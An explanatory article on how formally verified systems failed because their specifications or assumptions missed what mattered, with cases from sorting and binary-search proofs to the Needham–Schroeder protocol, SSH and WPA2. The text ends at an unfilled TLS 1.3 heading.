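# Verified systems that failed because the specification missed what mattered

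## What does a proof about a system establish?

Formal verification means showing, by mathematical proof or exhaustive search, that a system meets a specification, which is a precise statement of how the system should behave. A proof covers every input the specification admits, whereas a test checks a program's results on only some inputs. Researchers have formally verified cryptographic protocols, compilers, operating-system kernels, image classifiers and smart contracts (programs that hold and move money on a blockchain). Builders of aircraft and spacecraft have mostly relied on a weaker method, certification, in which they test and review software against approved requirements.

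Some verified systems failed because the proof contained a mistake. Others had a correct proof, but the specification was flawed or the proof relied on a false assumption about the world.

### From the program to the world

Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that works out what a system is for, has a compact way to describe this gap. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set it out in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997). They had started, as Zave recalls, from the feeling that they could not write meaningful specifications until they better understood some basic issues, among them what it means to refine a requirement. Their frame has four parts:

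- R, the requirement, is what people want to be true in the world once the system runs.
- W, the environment assumptions, are statements about users, networks, hardware or physics that should hold whatever the system does.
- S, the specification, describes the system's behaviour where it meets the world, at its inputs and outputs.
- P is the program.

In the definitions that the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* page takes from the paper, a requirement expresses a wish and an assumption states a fact. Two steps connect the parts:

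P satisfies S

S, W ⊢ R

The second line means that R follows from S and W by logic alone. In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) insists that anyone should be able to deduce R "with no further knowledge of the environment" (the paper uses E for W). A proof about a program normally covers only the first line.

*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) derives a specification for the computer controlling a zoo turnstile from the customer's requirement that entries never exceed payments. The computer cannot observe a visitor entering. It receives a signal when a coin drops and another when someone pushes the barrier to its halfway position, and it can lock or unlock the barrier. The derivation therefore also relies on facts about the turnstile. Pushes and entries alternate, and nobody can push a locked barrier. Hydraulic damping puts at least 750 milliseconds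 between a push and the entry that follows, and at least 10 more before the next push, so pushes are at least 760 milliseconds apart. The resulting specification refers only to signals. It says that once the number of pushes equals the number of coins, the computer must lock the barrier in under 760 milliseconds and keep it locked until another coin drops.

Suppose someone now proves that the program meets this specification. The zoo can still lose out in three ways.

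W becomes false if the damping wears enough that two visitors can push half a second apart. The program still locks after 700 milliseconds, as the specification allows, but by then the second visitor has gone through on the first one's coin.

Alternatively, the damping works, but the specification gives 1,000 milliseconds instead of 760. The program meets S and every statement in W is true, but S and W do not imply R, because a visitor who pushes after 800 milliseconds gets in free.

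The last possibility, that R leaves out something people care about, is easier to miss. The customer also wants anyone who has paid to be let in, so Jackson and Zave require that the computer not prevent another entry while coins outnumber entries. They chose counts over strict alternation of coins and entries so that a teacher could pay for a group. If a teacher inserts 20 coins for 20 children and a stranger slips in after the fifth child, the computer counts 20 pushes against 20 coins and locks the barrier with the last child outside. Both formal requirements still hold, because R does not specify that the people who enter must be the ones who were paid for.

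These failures call for different remedies. Logic can settle both lines of the frame, but it cannot show that W is true or that R is the right requirement. Easterbrook (2004) observes in *What are requirements?* that a computer could conceivably check a program against a precise specification, but someone has to study the world to learn whether the assumptions and requirements are right. His example is a door that opens to a valid password. The same program, meeting the same specification, may keep strangers out of an office but fail in a care home, where W is different because residents who cannot remember their passwords share them.

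Even the second line often gets less care than the first. Jackson and Zave concede that their own turnstile derivation is too informal to be a proof and skips some subtleties about pushing and entering.

### Two small programs

A specification for sorting a list of numbers might require only that each number in the output be less than or equal to the one after it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, since an empty list has no numbers to be out of order. The proof that it does would be short and valid.

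Susan Gerhart and Lawrence Yelowitz found that several published demonstrations of program proving had specified sorting by requiring only that the output be in order. Their paper, reprinted as an appendix to Gerhart's *Development of a Methodology for Classifying Software Errors* (1976), gives a one-line program that satisfies such a specification for any array by setting every element to 0. They credit the observation to Ralph London and Tony Hoare. The specifications omitted the requirement that the output be a permutation of the input, with the same items each appearing the same number of times.

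The requirement that the output be a permutation of the input can itself be specified too weakly. Proofs about sorting often use just three facts about permutations: every array is a permutation of itself, swapping two elements gives a permutation, and a permutation of a permutation is a permutation. Those facts are too weak to serve as the definition, because the relation "has the same sum" also satisfies all three. Under that relation, [2, 2, 2] would be an acceptable sorting of [3, 1, 2].

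If a sorting program's specification requires only that the output be in order, meeting it does not guarantee that the program meets the requirement, because the person who asked for sorting also wanted the output to contain their own data.

Binary search failed for a different reason. The algorithm finds a value in a sorted array by looking at the middle element, discarding the half that cannot contain the value, and repeating. Jon Bentley proved a version correct on paper in his book *Programming Pearls* (1986) and then tested it. Twenty years later Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reported that it contained a bug, and that the version he had written himself for Java's standard library had the same one, which had gone unreported for about nine years. The fault is in the line that finds the middle:

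`int mid = (low + high) / 2;`

In ordinary integer arithmetic, `(low + high) / 2` gives the average, rounded down, as Bentley's proof required. But a Java `int` has 32 bits and cannot exceed 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. In an array of 1.5 billion elements with the wanted value near the end, the search starts with low = 0 and high = 1,499,999,999, so the first middle position is 749,999,999. The value lies to the right, so low becomes 750,000,000. The next sum should be 2,249,999,999, which does not fit and wraps round to −2,044,967,297. Halving that gives −1,022,483,648, and Java stops with an error because no array has a negative position. In C, the consequences are unpredictable.

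The shortest array that can trigger the overflow has 2³⁰ + 1 elements, a little over a billion (Bloch gives the threshold as 2³⁰). At four bytes per element, that array takes up more than four gigabytes, which helps explain why nobody's tests found the fault in the 1980s.

Writing `low + (high - low) / 2` avoids the overflow. Bloch also offered a fix for C and C++, but it again relied on an assumption about arithmetic that the language did not guarantee. It still added two signed numbers, and the C standard leaves the result undefined when such a sum overflows, so the fix had to be corrected in 2008.

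This case can be classed as a false environment assumption, since the proof treated machine integers as unbounded, but the classification is a little arbitrary because one can move a condition between the assumptions and the specification. *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025), from the newsletter Computer Things, lists the bug under "wrong property" but says "wrong assumption" would do as well. Users need the condition to be written down, wherever it is placed. If Bentley had reasoned with 32-bit addition, the step about the average would have failed, and he would have had to limit the array's length or change the line.

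A more recent example from the same newsletter shows how reasonable a weak specification can look. Leftpad is a tiny function that adds characters to the front of a text until the text reaches a given width. Several people have written implementations with machine-checked proofs, meaning that a computer program has checked every step. One of them, written in the Lean proof language, adds too little padding to a Hebrew letter that carries several marks. The proofs concern the length of the text as the programming language counts it, but users want columns to line up on a screen. For most English text, the count is a good proxy for that. Proving visual alignment itself would be a large undertaking, because the core Unicode standard, which governs how computers represent the world's scripts, runs to 1,243 pages, and alignment also depends on the font.

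### What the proof leaves to trust

All of these failures can occur even when the proof is valid. An invalid proof establishes nothing about P and S, because its conclusion does not follow from its premises. How likely a proof is to be invalid depends on who or what checked it.

People check a paper proof by reading it. Such proofs usually concern an idealised algorithm or protocol, so a user has to trust both the reasoning and that the running code matches the idealised version. Binary search failed because the code did not match.

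A machine-checked proof removes most doubt about the reasoning. The author writes the proof in the language of a proof assistant such as Lean, Coq or Isabelle, and the assistant accepts it only if each step obeys the rules of logic. According to Computer Things, bugs in the assistants are far rarer than every other way verified code can go wrong. A more mundane risk is that an author forgets to remove a placeholder, since most assistants have a command that accepts a statement without proof.

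A proof about source code relies on a mathematical description of the programming language, which may be wrong. The running system also depends on a compiler to turn the source code into machine instructions, an operating system to load them, and a processor to execute them. The trusted computing base is everything that must be right for the proof to apply to the running system but is not itself proved. A fault there can make the running system violate its specification, even though the theorem about the source code still holds.

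Within the software, the verification boundary separates proved code from code that is only trusted. The boundary is unusually visible in the programming language Rust, where programmers mark some blocks of code "unsafe". The compiler can rule out memory errors in ordinary "safe" code provided that the unsafe blocks contain none, which the programmer must ensure. A verified program that calls an unverified library has the same kind of boundary, but it is usually unmarked.

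Model checking uses a search instead of a written argument. A tool starts from a model's initial state, follows every possible step and reports any state that violates a property. The property is often an invariant, which should hold in every reachable state, such as "entries never exceed coins" for the turnstile. A simple search needs a finite number of states, but a coin count has no upper limit, so the modeller might cap it at three. The search would then miss any fault that appears only after a fourth coin. Anyone who relies on the result assumes that the tool works correctly, that the model matches the system, and that the cap hides no faults.

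Certification and testing against requirements do not produce a theorem. Reviewers confirm that each approved requirement has tests and that the software passes them. Confidence in how the software handles any untested input rests on trust or engineering judgement, so the term "trusted computing base" hardly applies. However, tests run the real program on a real processor, so they exercise parts of the system that a proof assumes work correctly.

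### Early trouble with published proofs

Gerhart and Yelowitz wrote in the first decade of serious work on program proofs, when most proofs were on paper and textbooks were beginning to teach the method. Their table has twelve entries in three classes: faulty specifications, errors in programs built by systematic refinement, and errors in programs that came with a proof.

A computer had checked one of the faulty examples, a test for prime numbers that James King's 1969 dissertation used to demonstrate an automatic verifier. The program was supposed to set a variable J to 0 if a number is prime and to 1 if it is not. The formal specification consisted of two conditionals, one for when J is 0 and one for when J is 1. A program that sets J to 2 and stops satisfies both, because neither case ever arises. A proof of that program would be vacuous, meaning that it is valid but useless because its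 premises can never hold.

The proved programs failed in varied ways. London published a proof that a program for breaking text into lines output each word correctly, but he did not prove that it output every word, so the last one could remain in memory. The proof of a search routine in the language PL/I did not account for how compilers evaluate a condition with two parts. After an unsuccessful search, the routine could look one place past the end of the table, and it produced errors on an IBM 370/168 in December 1975. In a third program, which listed primes, a routine returned the position of the smallest remaining number instead of the number itself. The position of 2 was 0, so a loop that advanced by that amount never ended. The proof of this program was also defective, because it skipped the step connecting the stored data to the algorithm.

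Gerhart and Yelowitz came across these examples in their ordinary reading rather than by searching for them, so the collection gives no error rate. Some entries are points of dispute rather than plain mistakes. Most of the programs were teaching examples with small faults that were easy to fix. They included one of Gerhart's own errors, from her doctoral thesis, which proved a program for magic squares correct against a specification that a square full of zeros satisfies. She had been absorbed in the hard part of the proof and forgot to finish the specification.

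They advised testing programs as well as proving them, since running a few cases by hand would have exposed most of the faults in the proved programs. They also proposed an "absurd program test" for specifications, which is to look for the shortest program that meets the specification. If that program plainly fails to do what people wanted, the specification is inadequate. This test would have caught the sorting and magic-square examples in minutes. It would not have helped with binary search, where the specification was fine and the assumption about integers was not in it.

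## How did the Needham–Schroeder protocol pass a proof and then fall to an attack?

The faulty programs that Gerhart and Yelowitz collected were mostly small teaching examples, but the Needham–Schroeder public-key protocol was a well-known design in computer security. Seventeen years passed before anyone published the attack that broke its central exchange, and a proof of the protocol was in print for the last six.

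An authentication protocol is a fixed exchange of messages that lets two parties on a network check each other's identity. This one uses public-key encryption, in which each user publishes one key and keeps another secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with Alice's public key, but only her secret key can decrypt it. The protocol also uses nonces, random numbers that a user generates for a single run.

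### Three messages

Needham and Schroeder (1978), in *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers*, described a protocol of seven messages. Four of them fetch public keys from a server, and Alice and Bob can skip these if they already hold each other's keys. The other three do the authentication. Here {m}K stands for the message m encrypted with the key K, Ka and Kb are the public keys of Alice (A) and Bob (B), and Na and Nb are their nonces:

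1. Alice sends Bob {Na, A}Kb.
2. Bob replies with {Na, Nb}Ka.
3. Alice answers with {Nb}Kb.

Only Bob can decrypt message 1, so when Na comes back in message 2, Alice concludes that Bob is there. In the same way, only Alice can decrypt message 2, so when Nb comes back, Bob concludes that he is talking to Alice.

Needham and Schroeder assumed that an intruder could copy, alter and replay messages on every communication path, and could also send false ones. Since anyone can encrypt a message with Bob's public key, Bob needs a way to recognise Alice's later messages. They suggested numbering those messages from one of the nonces, Na or Nb, which no intruder would know. They ended the paper by warning that such protocols are "prone to extremely subtle errors that are unlikely to be detected in normal operation" and inviting others to find ways of verifying them.

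### A proof about beliefs

Needham himself helped to answer that invitation. Burrows, Abadi and Needham (1989), in *A Logic of Authentication*, introduced a formal logic, now called BAN after their initials, for working out what each participant is entitled to believe as messages arrive. Put into words, its formulas include:

- P believes X: P may act as though X is true.
- P said X: at some time, P sent a message that included X.
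- X is fresh: nobody sent X in any message before this run.
- X is a secret between P and Q: only P and Q know X, and possibly others whom they trust.

The analysis of this protocol relies mainly on two rules. Under the first, if P believes that Y is a secret between P and Q, and P receives a statement X combined with Y, then P believes that Q said X. Under the second, if P also believes that X is fresh, then P believes that Q believes X. The second rule depends on the assumption that participants believe whatever they send.

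Before applying the rules, an analyst has to rewrite each message as a formula, a step called idealisation. The real message 2 contains two numbers. In the idealised version, Bob sends the statement "Nb is a secret between Alice and Bob", combined with Na to prove where it came from. Message 3 becomes "Na is a secret between Alice and Bob, and Bob believes that Nb is too", combined with Nb. Burrows and colleagues justified the additions by arguing that Alice and Bob would not send these messages unless they held those beliefs.

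The short derivation starts from the assumptions that Alice and Bob each believe their own nonce is fresh and is a secret between the two of them. When message 3 arrives, Bob finds Nb in it, so by the first rule he believes that Alice said the rest. Because Nb is fresh, the whole message is fresh, and by the second rule Bob believes that Alice believes Na is their shared secret. Alice has already concluded from message 2 that Bob believes Nb is their shared secret. Burrows and colleagues concluded that the two could then exchange data or other keys securely.

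This proof was done by hand and concerned the idealised messages. Some of the paper's other derivations had been checked by machine, but the paper gives this one as a brief prose argument.

The exercise exposed a real weakness in the four messages that fetch keys. To complete the derivation, Burrows and colleagues had to assume that the public keys coming from the server were current, and nothing in those messages shows that they are. An intruder could replay an old public key whose matching private key had leaked. Dorothy Denning and Giovanni Maria Sacco had already pointed out this flaw, which timestamps would fix. The logic also helped Burrows and colleagues find two exploitable weaknesses in a protocol from X.509, then a draft international standard. BAN was good at checking whether a participant could tell a new message from an old one.

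### Lowe's attack

In *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, Lowe (1995) showed how to defeat the three authentication messages without breaking any encryption. The intruder (I) is an ordinary user of the network with his own public key, Ki. Alice opens a session with the intruder in good faith. He then starts a second session with Bob, pretending to be Alice.

| Step | Session | From and to | Message |
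|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | Alice to the intruder | {Na, A}Ki |
| 2 | Second | The intruder, posing as Alice, to Bob | {Na, A}Kb |
| 3 | Second | Bob to Alice, but the intruder intercepts it | {Na, Nb}Ka |
| 4 | First | The intruder to Alice | {Na, Nb}Ka |
| 5 | First | Alice to the intruder | {Nb}Ki |
| 6 | Second | The intruder, posing as Alice, to Bob | {Nb}Kb |

In step 1 the intruder learns Na, because Alice encrypted it for him. He encrypts it again for Bob in step 2. Only Alice can read Bob's challenge in step 3, so the intruder forwards it to her unchanged. It contains Na and a new nonce, Nb, as Alice expects of the intruder's reply, so she decrypts it and returns Nb encrypted with the intruder's key. The intruder can then send Nb to Bob, who completes the run believing that he has a session with Alice.

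The intruder also knows both nonces, which Alice and Bob should have been able to use as shared secrets. Lowe points out that if Bob is a bank, the intruder can send it both nonces with the instruction "Transfer £1000 from my account to I's", and the bank will take the message as Alice's. Numbering later messages from Na or Nb would not protect them either, since the intruder knows the starting number.

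The repair is to put Bob's name in message 2:

2. Bob replies with {B, Na, Nb}Ka.

In step 4 Alice would now find Bob's name where she expects the intruder's, so she would not reply. Lowe notes that the change follows a principle from a 1994 report by Abadi and Needham, two of the three creators of BAN, that a message should explicitly name a participant whose identity is essential to its meaning. He conjectured that the revised protocol was safe, at least against attacks that do not exploit the encryption method, and left the proof for later.

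### From one small system to every size

Lowe's *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* (1996) modelled the protocol in CSP, a notation that describes a system as a set of processes exchanging messages. FDR, a model checker for CSP, compares two processes, a specification and an implementation. Lowe used it to check whether the specification allows every sequence of events that the implementation can perform.

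Lowe wrote a process for the most general intruder he could describe. It can overhear or intercept any message, decrypt anything encrypted with its own key, build new messages from the nonces it knows, and replay encrypted parts that it cannot read. FDR then tries every combination of these actions, so Lowe did not have to guess at an attack and program it in.

Lowe checked the original protocol against two specifications. It passed the first, which allows Alice to commit to a session with Bob only if Bob has taken part in a run with her. It failed the second, which allows Bob to commit to a session with Alice only if she has been running the protocol with him. FDR found a sequence of eight events after which Bob commits to a session with Alice, although she has only tried to contact the intruder. After Lowe added Bob's name to message 2, FDR found no attack. Most of these checks took less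 than two minutes.

The search covered only a system with one Alice and one Bob, each with a single nonce and so able to run the protocol only once. A larger system might have faults that this one lacks, so Lowe proved by hand that if a system of any size could be attacked, the small one could be too.

The argument for Bob's side shows why the name matters. Suppose the intruder is posing as Alice in a run with Bob. He needs Nb, which Bob has sent in {B, Na, Nb}Ka. Only Alice can decrypt that, so he has to replay it to her as message 2 in another run. She will answer only if she thinks she is talking to Bob, because his name is inside. So Alice really was running the protocol with Bob, and there is no deception. In the original protocol, message 2 doesn't include Bob's name, so the argument fails because Alice could answer while running the protocol with someone else.

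In his proof, Lowe assumed that honest users never repeat a nonce, that the encrypted part of one message can never be mistaken for the encrypted part of a differently numbered message, and that honest users behave the same way whatever the value of a nonce they receive. The last assumption let him replace any number of cooperating intruders with one.

### Was the 1989 proof wrong?

Lowe calls the BAN derivation "an incorrect proof". In *The Descent of BAN*, Lawrence Paulson, a Cambridge computer scientist who worked with Needham, instead treats the matter as a disagreement about working assumptions. He writes that in the traditional threat model all criminals are outsiders, whereas Lowe's attacker is a misbehaving insider.

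It is hard to find a bad step in the derivation, and a proof assistant would have accepted it from the same premises. The problem is in the premises. The derivation assumes at the start that Bob believes Nb is a secret between himself and Alice, and this belief becomes false at step 5 of the attack, when Alice sends Nb to the intruder. Burrows and colleagues state in their introduction that they do not try to deal with an untrustworthy participant or to detect the unauthorised release of secrets.

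The idealisation also hid the problem. In the idealised message 2, Bob tells Alice that Nb is a secret between Alice and Bob, so the formula includes his name, but the real message 2 contains no name. In effect, Burrows and colleagues proved something about a protocol that already contained Lowe's repair, while anyone who implemented the published messages would have left the repair out.

On Paulson's reading, the derivation is valid for a network where everyone with a registered key is honest. Lowe's attack cannot begin on such a network because it needs Alice to encrypt a message with the intruder's key. The remedy would be to state explicitly who may hold a key, then check whether that is true of the network in question.

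Lowe's attack hurts Bob, although it was Alice who contacted the enemy. Paulson (1998) makes this point in *The Inductive Approach to Verifying Cryptographic Protocols* to answer the objection that Lowe found no attack at all, since anyone careless enough to talk to the enemy can hardly expect guarantees. Alice's own guarantees are adequate, but Bob's depend on Alice being careful about whom she contacts, which is a stronger assumption than her being honest. The attack also works if Alice contacts an honest user whose secret key has leaked. So the outsider model is safe to use only if no user is ever dishonest or ever loses a key. That is a lot to assume in the "large networks of computers" for which Needham and Schroeder wrote their protocol.

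Paulson also established what the original protocol does guarantee. Using the proof assistant Isabelle, he modelled a spy whom the other users accept as honest and who holds the secret keys of an arbitrary set of compromised users. When he tried to prove that Nb stays secret, one case remained to be ruled out: Alice has started a run with a compromised user and has received a message containing Na and Nb. He could not rule it out, because it is Lowe's attack. He could prove the weaker result that if Bob gets Nb back, Alice sent Nb to somebody. Bob therefore learns that Alice is present, but not that she meant to talk to him. That might be enough for a service that only needs to check whether a user is online, but it is plainly not enough for a bank.

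Paulson's account of the 1989 proof fits the text better than the word "incorrect" does. But Lowe's complaint is partly justified when applied to the conclusion that Alice and Bob could now exchange data securely. The text doesn't repeat there that the proof excluded dishonest users, so a reader would have had to remember a sentence from the introduction, some thirty pages earlier.

The BAN paper did contain at least one real mistake. Burrows and colleagues said that one of the nonces in another protocol, by Dave Otway and Owen Rees, did not need encryption. Paulson reports that leaving it unencrypted would let an intruder pose as Bob to Alice even when Bob was absent. The logic also ignores everything sent unencrypted, so one could use it to "verify" a protocol that broadcasts its session key. Paulson thinks some critics misunderstood what the logic was for. Burrows and colleagues assumed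 that protocols do not give secrets away, and he finds this defensible because specialists already had other ways to check for leaks.

Even when a model includes insiders, its other assumptions can be disputed. Paulson's other example is a contract-signing protocol by Zhou and Gollmann, which should give both parties evidence of the other's participation, or give it to neither. Gürgens and Rudolph found that Alice could cheat by waiting until the trusted third party had deleted its records of the first run, then reusing the old session identifier. She ends up with evidence of Bob's participation, but he can no longer get evidence of hers. A typical formal model would give the third party unlimited storage, so the attack would fail there.

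### The encryption that the repair needs

Paulson then proved the repaired protocol secure in Isabelle for any number of runs. With Bob's name in message 2, a secret Nb can belong to only one responder. In the case he had been unable to prove before, that responder would have to be both Bob, who is honest, and the compromised user, which is a contradiction.

His machine-checked proof and Lowe's earlier one share a large environment assumption, perfect encryption. Nobody can learn anything from an encrypted message, or alter it, without the right key. Researchers usually express this through the Dolev–Yao model, which treats messages as symbols in an algebra. Decrypting an encrypted message with the matching key gives back the original, and an attacker has no other way in. Real encryption works on numbers, and an attacker can do arithmetic on them. (Attackers of several later protocols also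 worked outside the provers' models.)

Lowe wrote that his proof does not hold for some uses of cipher block chaining, a way of encrypting a long message block by block, because an intruder may be able to split the encrypted message into separately encrypted pieces. If the intruder could replace Bob's name in message 2 with his own, the original attack would work again.

Warinschi (2003), in *A Computational Analysis of the Needham-Schroeder Protocol*, showed that the repaired protocol can be insecure if its encryption has only chosen-plaintext security. Under this standard, an attacker who can encrypt anything he likes still learns nothing about the content of a given encrypted message. The stronger standard, chosen-ciphertext security, requires this to remain true even if he can also have other encrypted messages of his choice decrypted. Warinschi's attack works when the protocol uses a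 version of ElGamal, a standard public-key scheme that hides a message's content but does not stop people from changing it. If the hidden number is 5, anyone can multiply part of the encrypted message by 3, and the recipient will decrypt it as 15.

Warinschi also proved that the repaired protocol does achieve mutual authentication if the encryption is secure against chosen-ciphertext attack. So the conclusion of the symbolic proofs holds for some encryption schemes and fails for others, and an implementer could not use the symbolic model to determine which schemes were safe.

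In *Justifying a Dolev-Yao Model under Active Attacks* (2008), Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner reached a similar positive result by a different method, which they had first published at about the same time as Warinschi's. They defined an idealised library of cryptographic operations, close to the Dolev–Yao model, and proved that a real implementation is as secure as the ideal one against active attackers with realistic computing power. They could then prove the repaired protocol correct using only the ideal library, without probability theory, and the result carried over to real cryptography. Their implementation needs chosen-ciphertext security and some small additions, such as tags on the encrypted messages.

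Warinschi proved stronger properties, but he worked directly with the cryptography, and Backes and colleagues consider long proofs of that kind very easy to get wrong by hand. They also wrote their own proof about the library by hand. They worked through its details over 68 pages, found errors as they went, and encouraged readers to double-check the result.

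## Why were SSH, Wi-Fi and TLS attacked after security proofs?

Researchers produced security proofs for SSH, the Wi-Fi protocol WPA2 and TLS 1.3, but each protocol later suffered an attack that relied on something their models had left out. The protocol that Lowe broke has only three messages, while the standard that defines Wi-Fi security has more than three thousand pages, too many for anyone to reason about at once. To prove anything about a protocol of that size, researchers pick out a part, simplify it and state what an attacker may do to it.

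Cryptographers often set up these proofs as a game. The attacker may make certain requests, such as the encryption of a message of his choice, and he wins if he learns or alters something he should not. The proof shows that anyone who wins noticeably more often than by guessing could also break one of the components, such as the cipher. The theorem does not cover an attacker who can do something the game does not allow.

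### A length field missing from the SSH model

SSH (Secure Shell) is the protocol administrators use to log in to remote servers. A client and a server first agree on secret keys in a handshake, then exchange encrypted packets. Each packet begins with a 32-bit field giving its length and ends with a message authentication code (MAC), a tag that the sender computes from the packet's contents, a sequence number and a secret key. If someone alters the packet, the tag no longer matches and the receiver closes the connection. SSH never transmits the sequence number. Each side counts packets for itself, so a missing or repeated packet should make the two counts differ.

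Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre (2002), in *Breaking and Provably Repairing the SSH Authenticated Encryption Scheme*, found a theoretical weakness in SSH's authenticated encryption. An attacker with enough control over the network could choose two messages and tell which one SSH had encrypted. They proposed several small changes and proved on paper that the modified schemes protect privacy and integrity against chosen-ciphertext attacks, the stronger standard that the repaired Needham–Schroeder protocol also needs. In a draft for SSH developers, Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre (2003) limited the claim to the "symmetric cryptographic portion" of an application, which excludes the handshake.

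Seven years after the proof, Albrecht, Paterson and Watson, in *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH* (2009), recovered parts of encrypted messages from OpenSSH, the dominant implementation. Their attack relies on cipher block chaining (CBC), then the usual way of encrypting SSH packets. A receiver decrypts each block as follows:

pᵢ = cᵢ₋₁ ⊕ D(cᵢ)

Here cᵢ is an encrypted block, pᵢ is the matching block of the message, and D is decryption with the secret key. The operation ⊕ gives 1 at each bit where two blocks differ and 0 where they agree. Suppose an attacker copies an encrypted block and sends it as the start of a new packet. The server decrypts it and combines the result with a different preceding block, giving p′ instead of pᵢ. The attacker has seen both preceding blocks on the network, so any bit of p′ he learns gives him the bit in the same position of pᵢ.

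The attacker can learn bits of p′ from the server's behaviour. The server reads the first 32 bits as the packet's length before it checks the tag, because it needs the length to find where the packet ends. It then waits for that much data. If the attacker sends further blocks one at a time, the server eventually has enough, finds that the tag is wrong and closes the connection. The amount of data it accepted reveals the length, and with it 32 bits of the message. This would always work in the bare protocol, but the attacker would have to send about 2²⁷ blocks on average, or two gigabytes.

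The attack took less effort against OpenSSH but was less likely to succeed. OpenSSH checked at once whether the packet length was reasonable, as the SSH standard advised for resisting denial-of-service attacks. The first check rejected any length above 2¹⁸ bytes, so a length could pass only if its first 14 bits were zero. A block that decrypts to effectively random bits passes with probability 2⁻¹⁴, or about 1 in 16,000. OpenSSH sent an error message if this check failed, but closed the connection without one if the next check failed. The attacker could therefore tell when the first check had passed, and so learn 14 bits.

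The second check required the packet to be a whole number of blocks, which fixed four more bits. The packet passed both checks with probability 2⁻¹⁸, about 1 in 262,000, in which case the server began to wait. The attacker could then find the other 14 bits by counting blocks, which gave him all 32.

A failed attempt ended the connection, so the attack was practical mainly where the same secret, such as a password, appeared in the same place in many connections. Albrecht and colleagues confirmed the 32-bit attack only on a server they had altered to pass the first check about a quarter of the time. Against the unaltered server, the 14-bit attack succeeded several times, but the 32-bit attack did not succeed in the time they had.

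None of this could happen in the 2002 model, where decryption takes a complete packet and returns either the message or a single error symbol. The length field is also missing, so an attacker in the model cannot deliver a packet in pieces, watch how long the server waits, or tell one failure from another.

The attack also applied to one of the variants that Bellare and colleagues had proved secure, which starts each packet with a fresh random block. Albrecht and colleagues found that adding this variant to OpenSSH in the obvious way would make it at least as vulnerable as the existing version. Because the random block travels with the packet, an attacker could choose it and recover 32 bits of a repeated secret with certainty in at most 16,400 connections. Three other proved variants resisted the attack, but Albrecht and colleagues warned that resisting it was not the same as having a proof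 that covered it.

Some natural fixes would also have failed. Removing the length checks would have made the attack certain to succeed, and computing the tag from the encrypted data instead of the message would have left the length field just as exposed.

In *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption* (2010), Paterson and Watson built the missing features into a new model. In it, encrypted data arrives in fragments, which the receiver buffers, and the encrypted length determines when a packet is complete. They proved in this model that SSH keeps messages confidential in counter mode, which encrypts successive values of a counter and combines the results with the message. In *A Surfeit of SSH Cipher Suites* (2016), Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues corrected and extended a more general model from 2012 and used it to prove three newer encryption modes secure. They also found that OpenSSH's fix for CBC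 had left a timing difference that an attacker could use instead of counting bytes.

### Two proofs for Wi-Fi and the gap between them

WPA2 encrypts the traffic between a device and a Wi-Fi router. In its four-way handshake, the device and router derive a fresh session key from a secret they already share, such as one computed from the Wi-Fi password. A separate protocol, usually CCMP, then encrypts the data with that key. For each packet, CCMP generates a keystream, a random-looking run of bits, from the key and a nonce, and combines it with the data using ⊕. The nonce is a packet counter that starts from a fixed value when a device installs the key and goes up by one with every packet.

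The handshake and CCMP both had security proofs. In 2005, researchers published proofs showing that the handshake keeps the session key secret and that each side is talking to the right partner. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020) call these proof sketches in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*. The CCMP proof showed that the encryption is secure as long as no nonce repeats under the same key. The condition matters because a repeated nonce gives two packets the same keystream. Combining the packets with ⊕ cancels the keystream, and anyone who knows one message can then read the other.

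In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens found a way to make a nonce repeat. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* traces the problem to a feature for coping with lost messages. A device installs the session key after receiving message 3 of the handshake, then confirms with message 4. If message 4 does not arrive, the router resends message 3, and the device installs the same key again, which resets the nonce to its starting value. An attacker can cause this by blocking message 4, and the device's next packets then reuse earlier nonces.

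With CCMP, the attacker could decrypt and replay packets. Two other encryption protocols that Wi-Fi allows would also let him forge them. A Wi-Fi program common on Linux and Android fared worst. It cleared the key from memory after installing it, apparently because of a remark in the standard, so the second time it installed a key consisting entirely of zeros. Windows and iOS escaped the attack on the four-way handshake because they ignored a repeated message 3, which violated the standard. (A related attack on the key for broadcast messages, the group key, still worked against them.)

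As Vanhoef points out, the attack does not contradict the handshake proof. The session key stays secret, and the attacker cannot impersonate the device or the router, but the proof does not model when a device should install the key. The attack does not contradict the theorem about CCMP either, because the theorem's condition no longer held. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the encryption's environment assumptions W included a statement that the handshake had to make true, but nobody had included it in the handshake's specification S.

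Cremers and colleagues give three reasons why the 2005 analysis could not have revealed the attack:

- It did not consider the properties of the encryption that would use the keys.
- It modelled each handshake as a straight line of messages, without the loops that let a device receive message 3 twice.
- It left out every counter except the one for the group key, and it stated as an invariant that this counter only increases. For devices that follow the standard, that is false.

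The last reason makes Vanhoef's account slightly too generous. Besides being incomplete about the session key, the analysis was wrong about the group key's counter. It also included a theorem about combining protocols, which might have reassured readers who did not notice that it covered combining the handshakes with each other and with TLS, but not with data encryption.

*Release the Kraken* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2018) showed that the official repair could be bypassed too. When a device wakes from a power-saving mode, it exchanges messages with the router, some of which carry a group key. By mixing these with handshake messages, an attacker could get the device to install a new group key and then reinstall an older one. Vanhoef and Piessens concluded that preventing reinstallation was harder than expected and that formal models of the standard would help.

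Cremers and colleagues built such a model in Tamarin, an automated prover for security protocols. They started from the Dolev–Yao attacker, who controls the network but cannot break encryption, and added one rule that lets him learn the key if he obtains two different messages encrypted with the same key and nonce. This rule gives him more power than a real attacker would have, so a proof against him also covers weaker attackers. The model includes repeated messages, power-saving mode and any number of devices and sessions.

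Without countermeasures, the model reproduces the 2017 attack, which is good evidence that it contains the features that matter. Two countermeasures from Vanhoef and Piessens require a device never to reset the nonce of a key already in use and to delete its group key before it goes to sleep. With both in place, Tamarin proved that the keys stay secret and that the four-way handshake authenticates both sides. The analysis needed about 70 lemmas and roughly two hours of computing, nearly all of it to show that neither side reuses a nonce. It does not cover mistakes in particular implementations, and Cremers and colleagues left open whether a device could still reinstall an old group key, which would let an attacker replay broadcasts.

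### Talking to oneself in TLS 1.3

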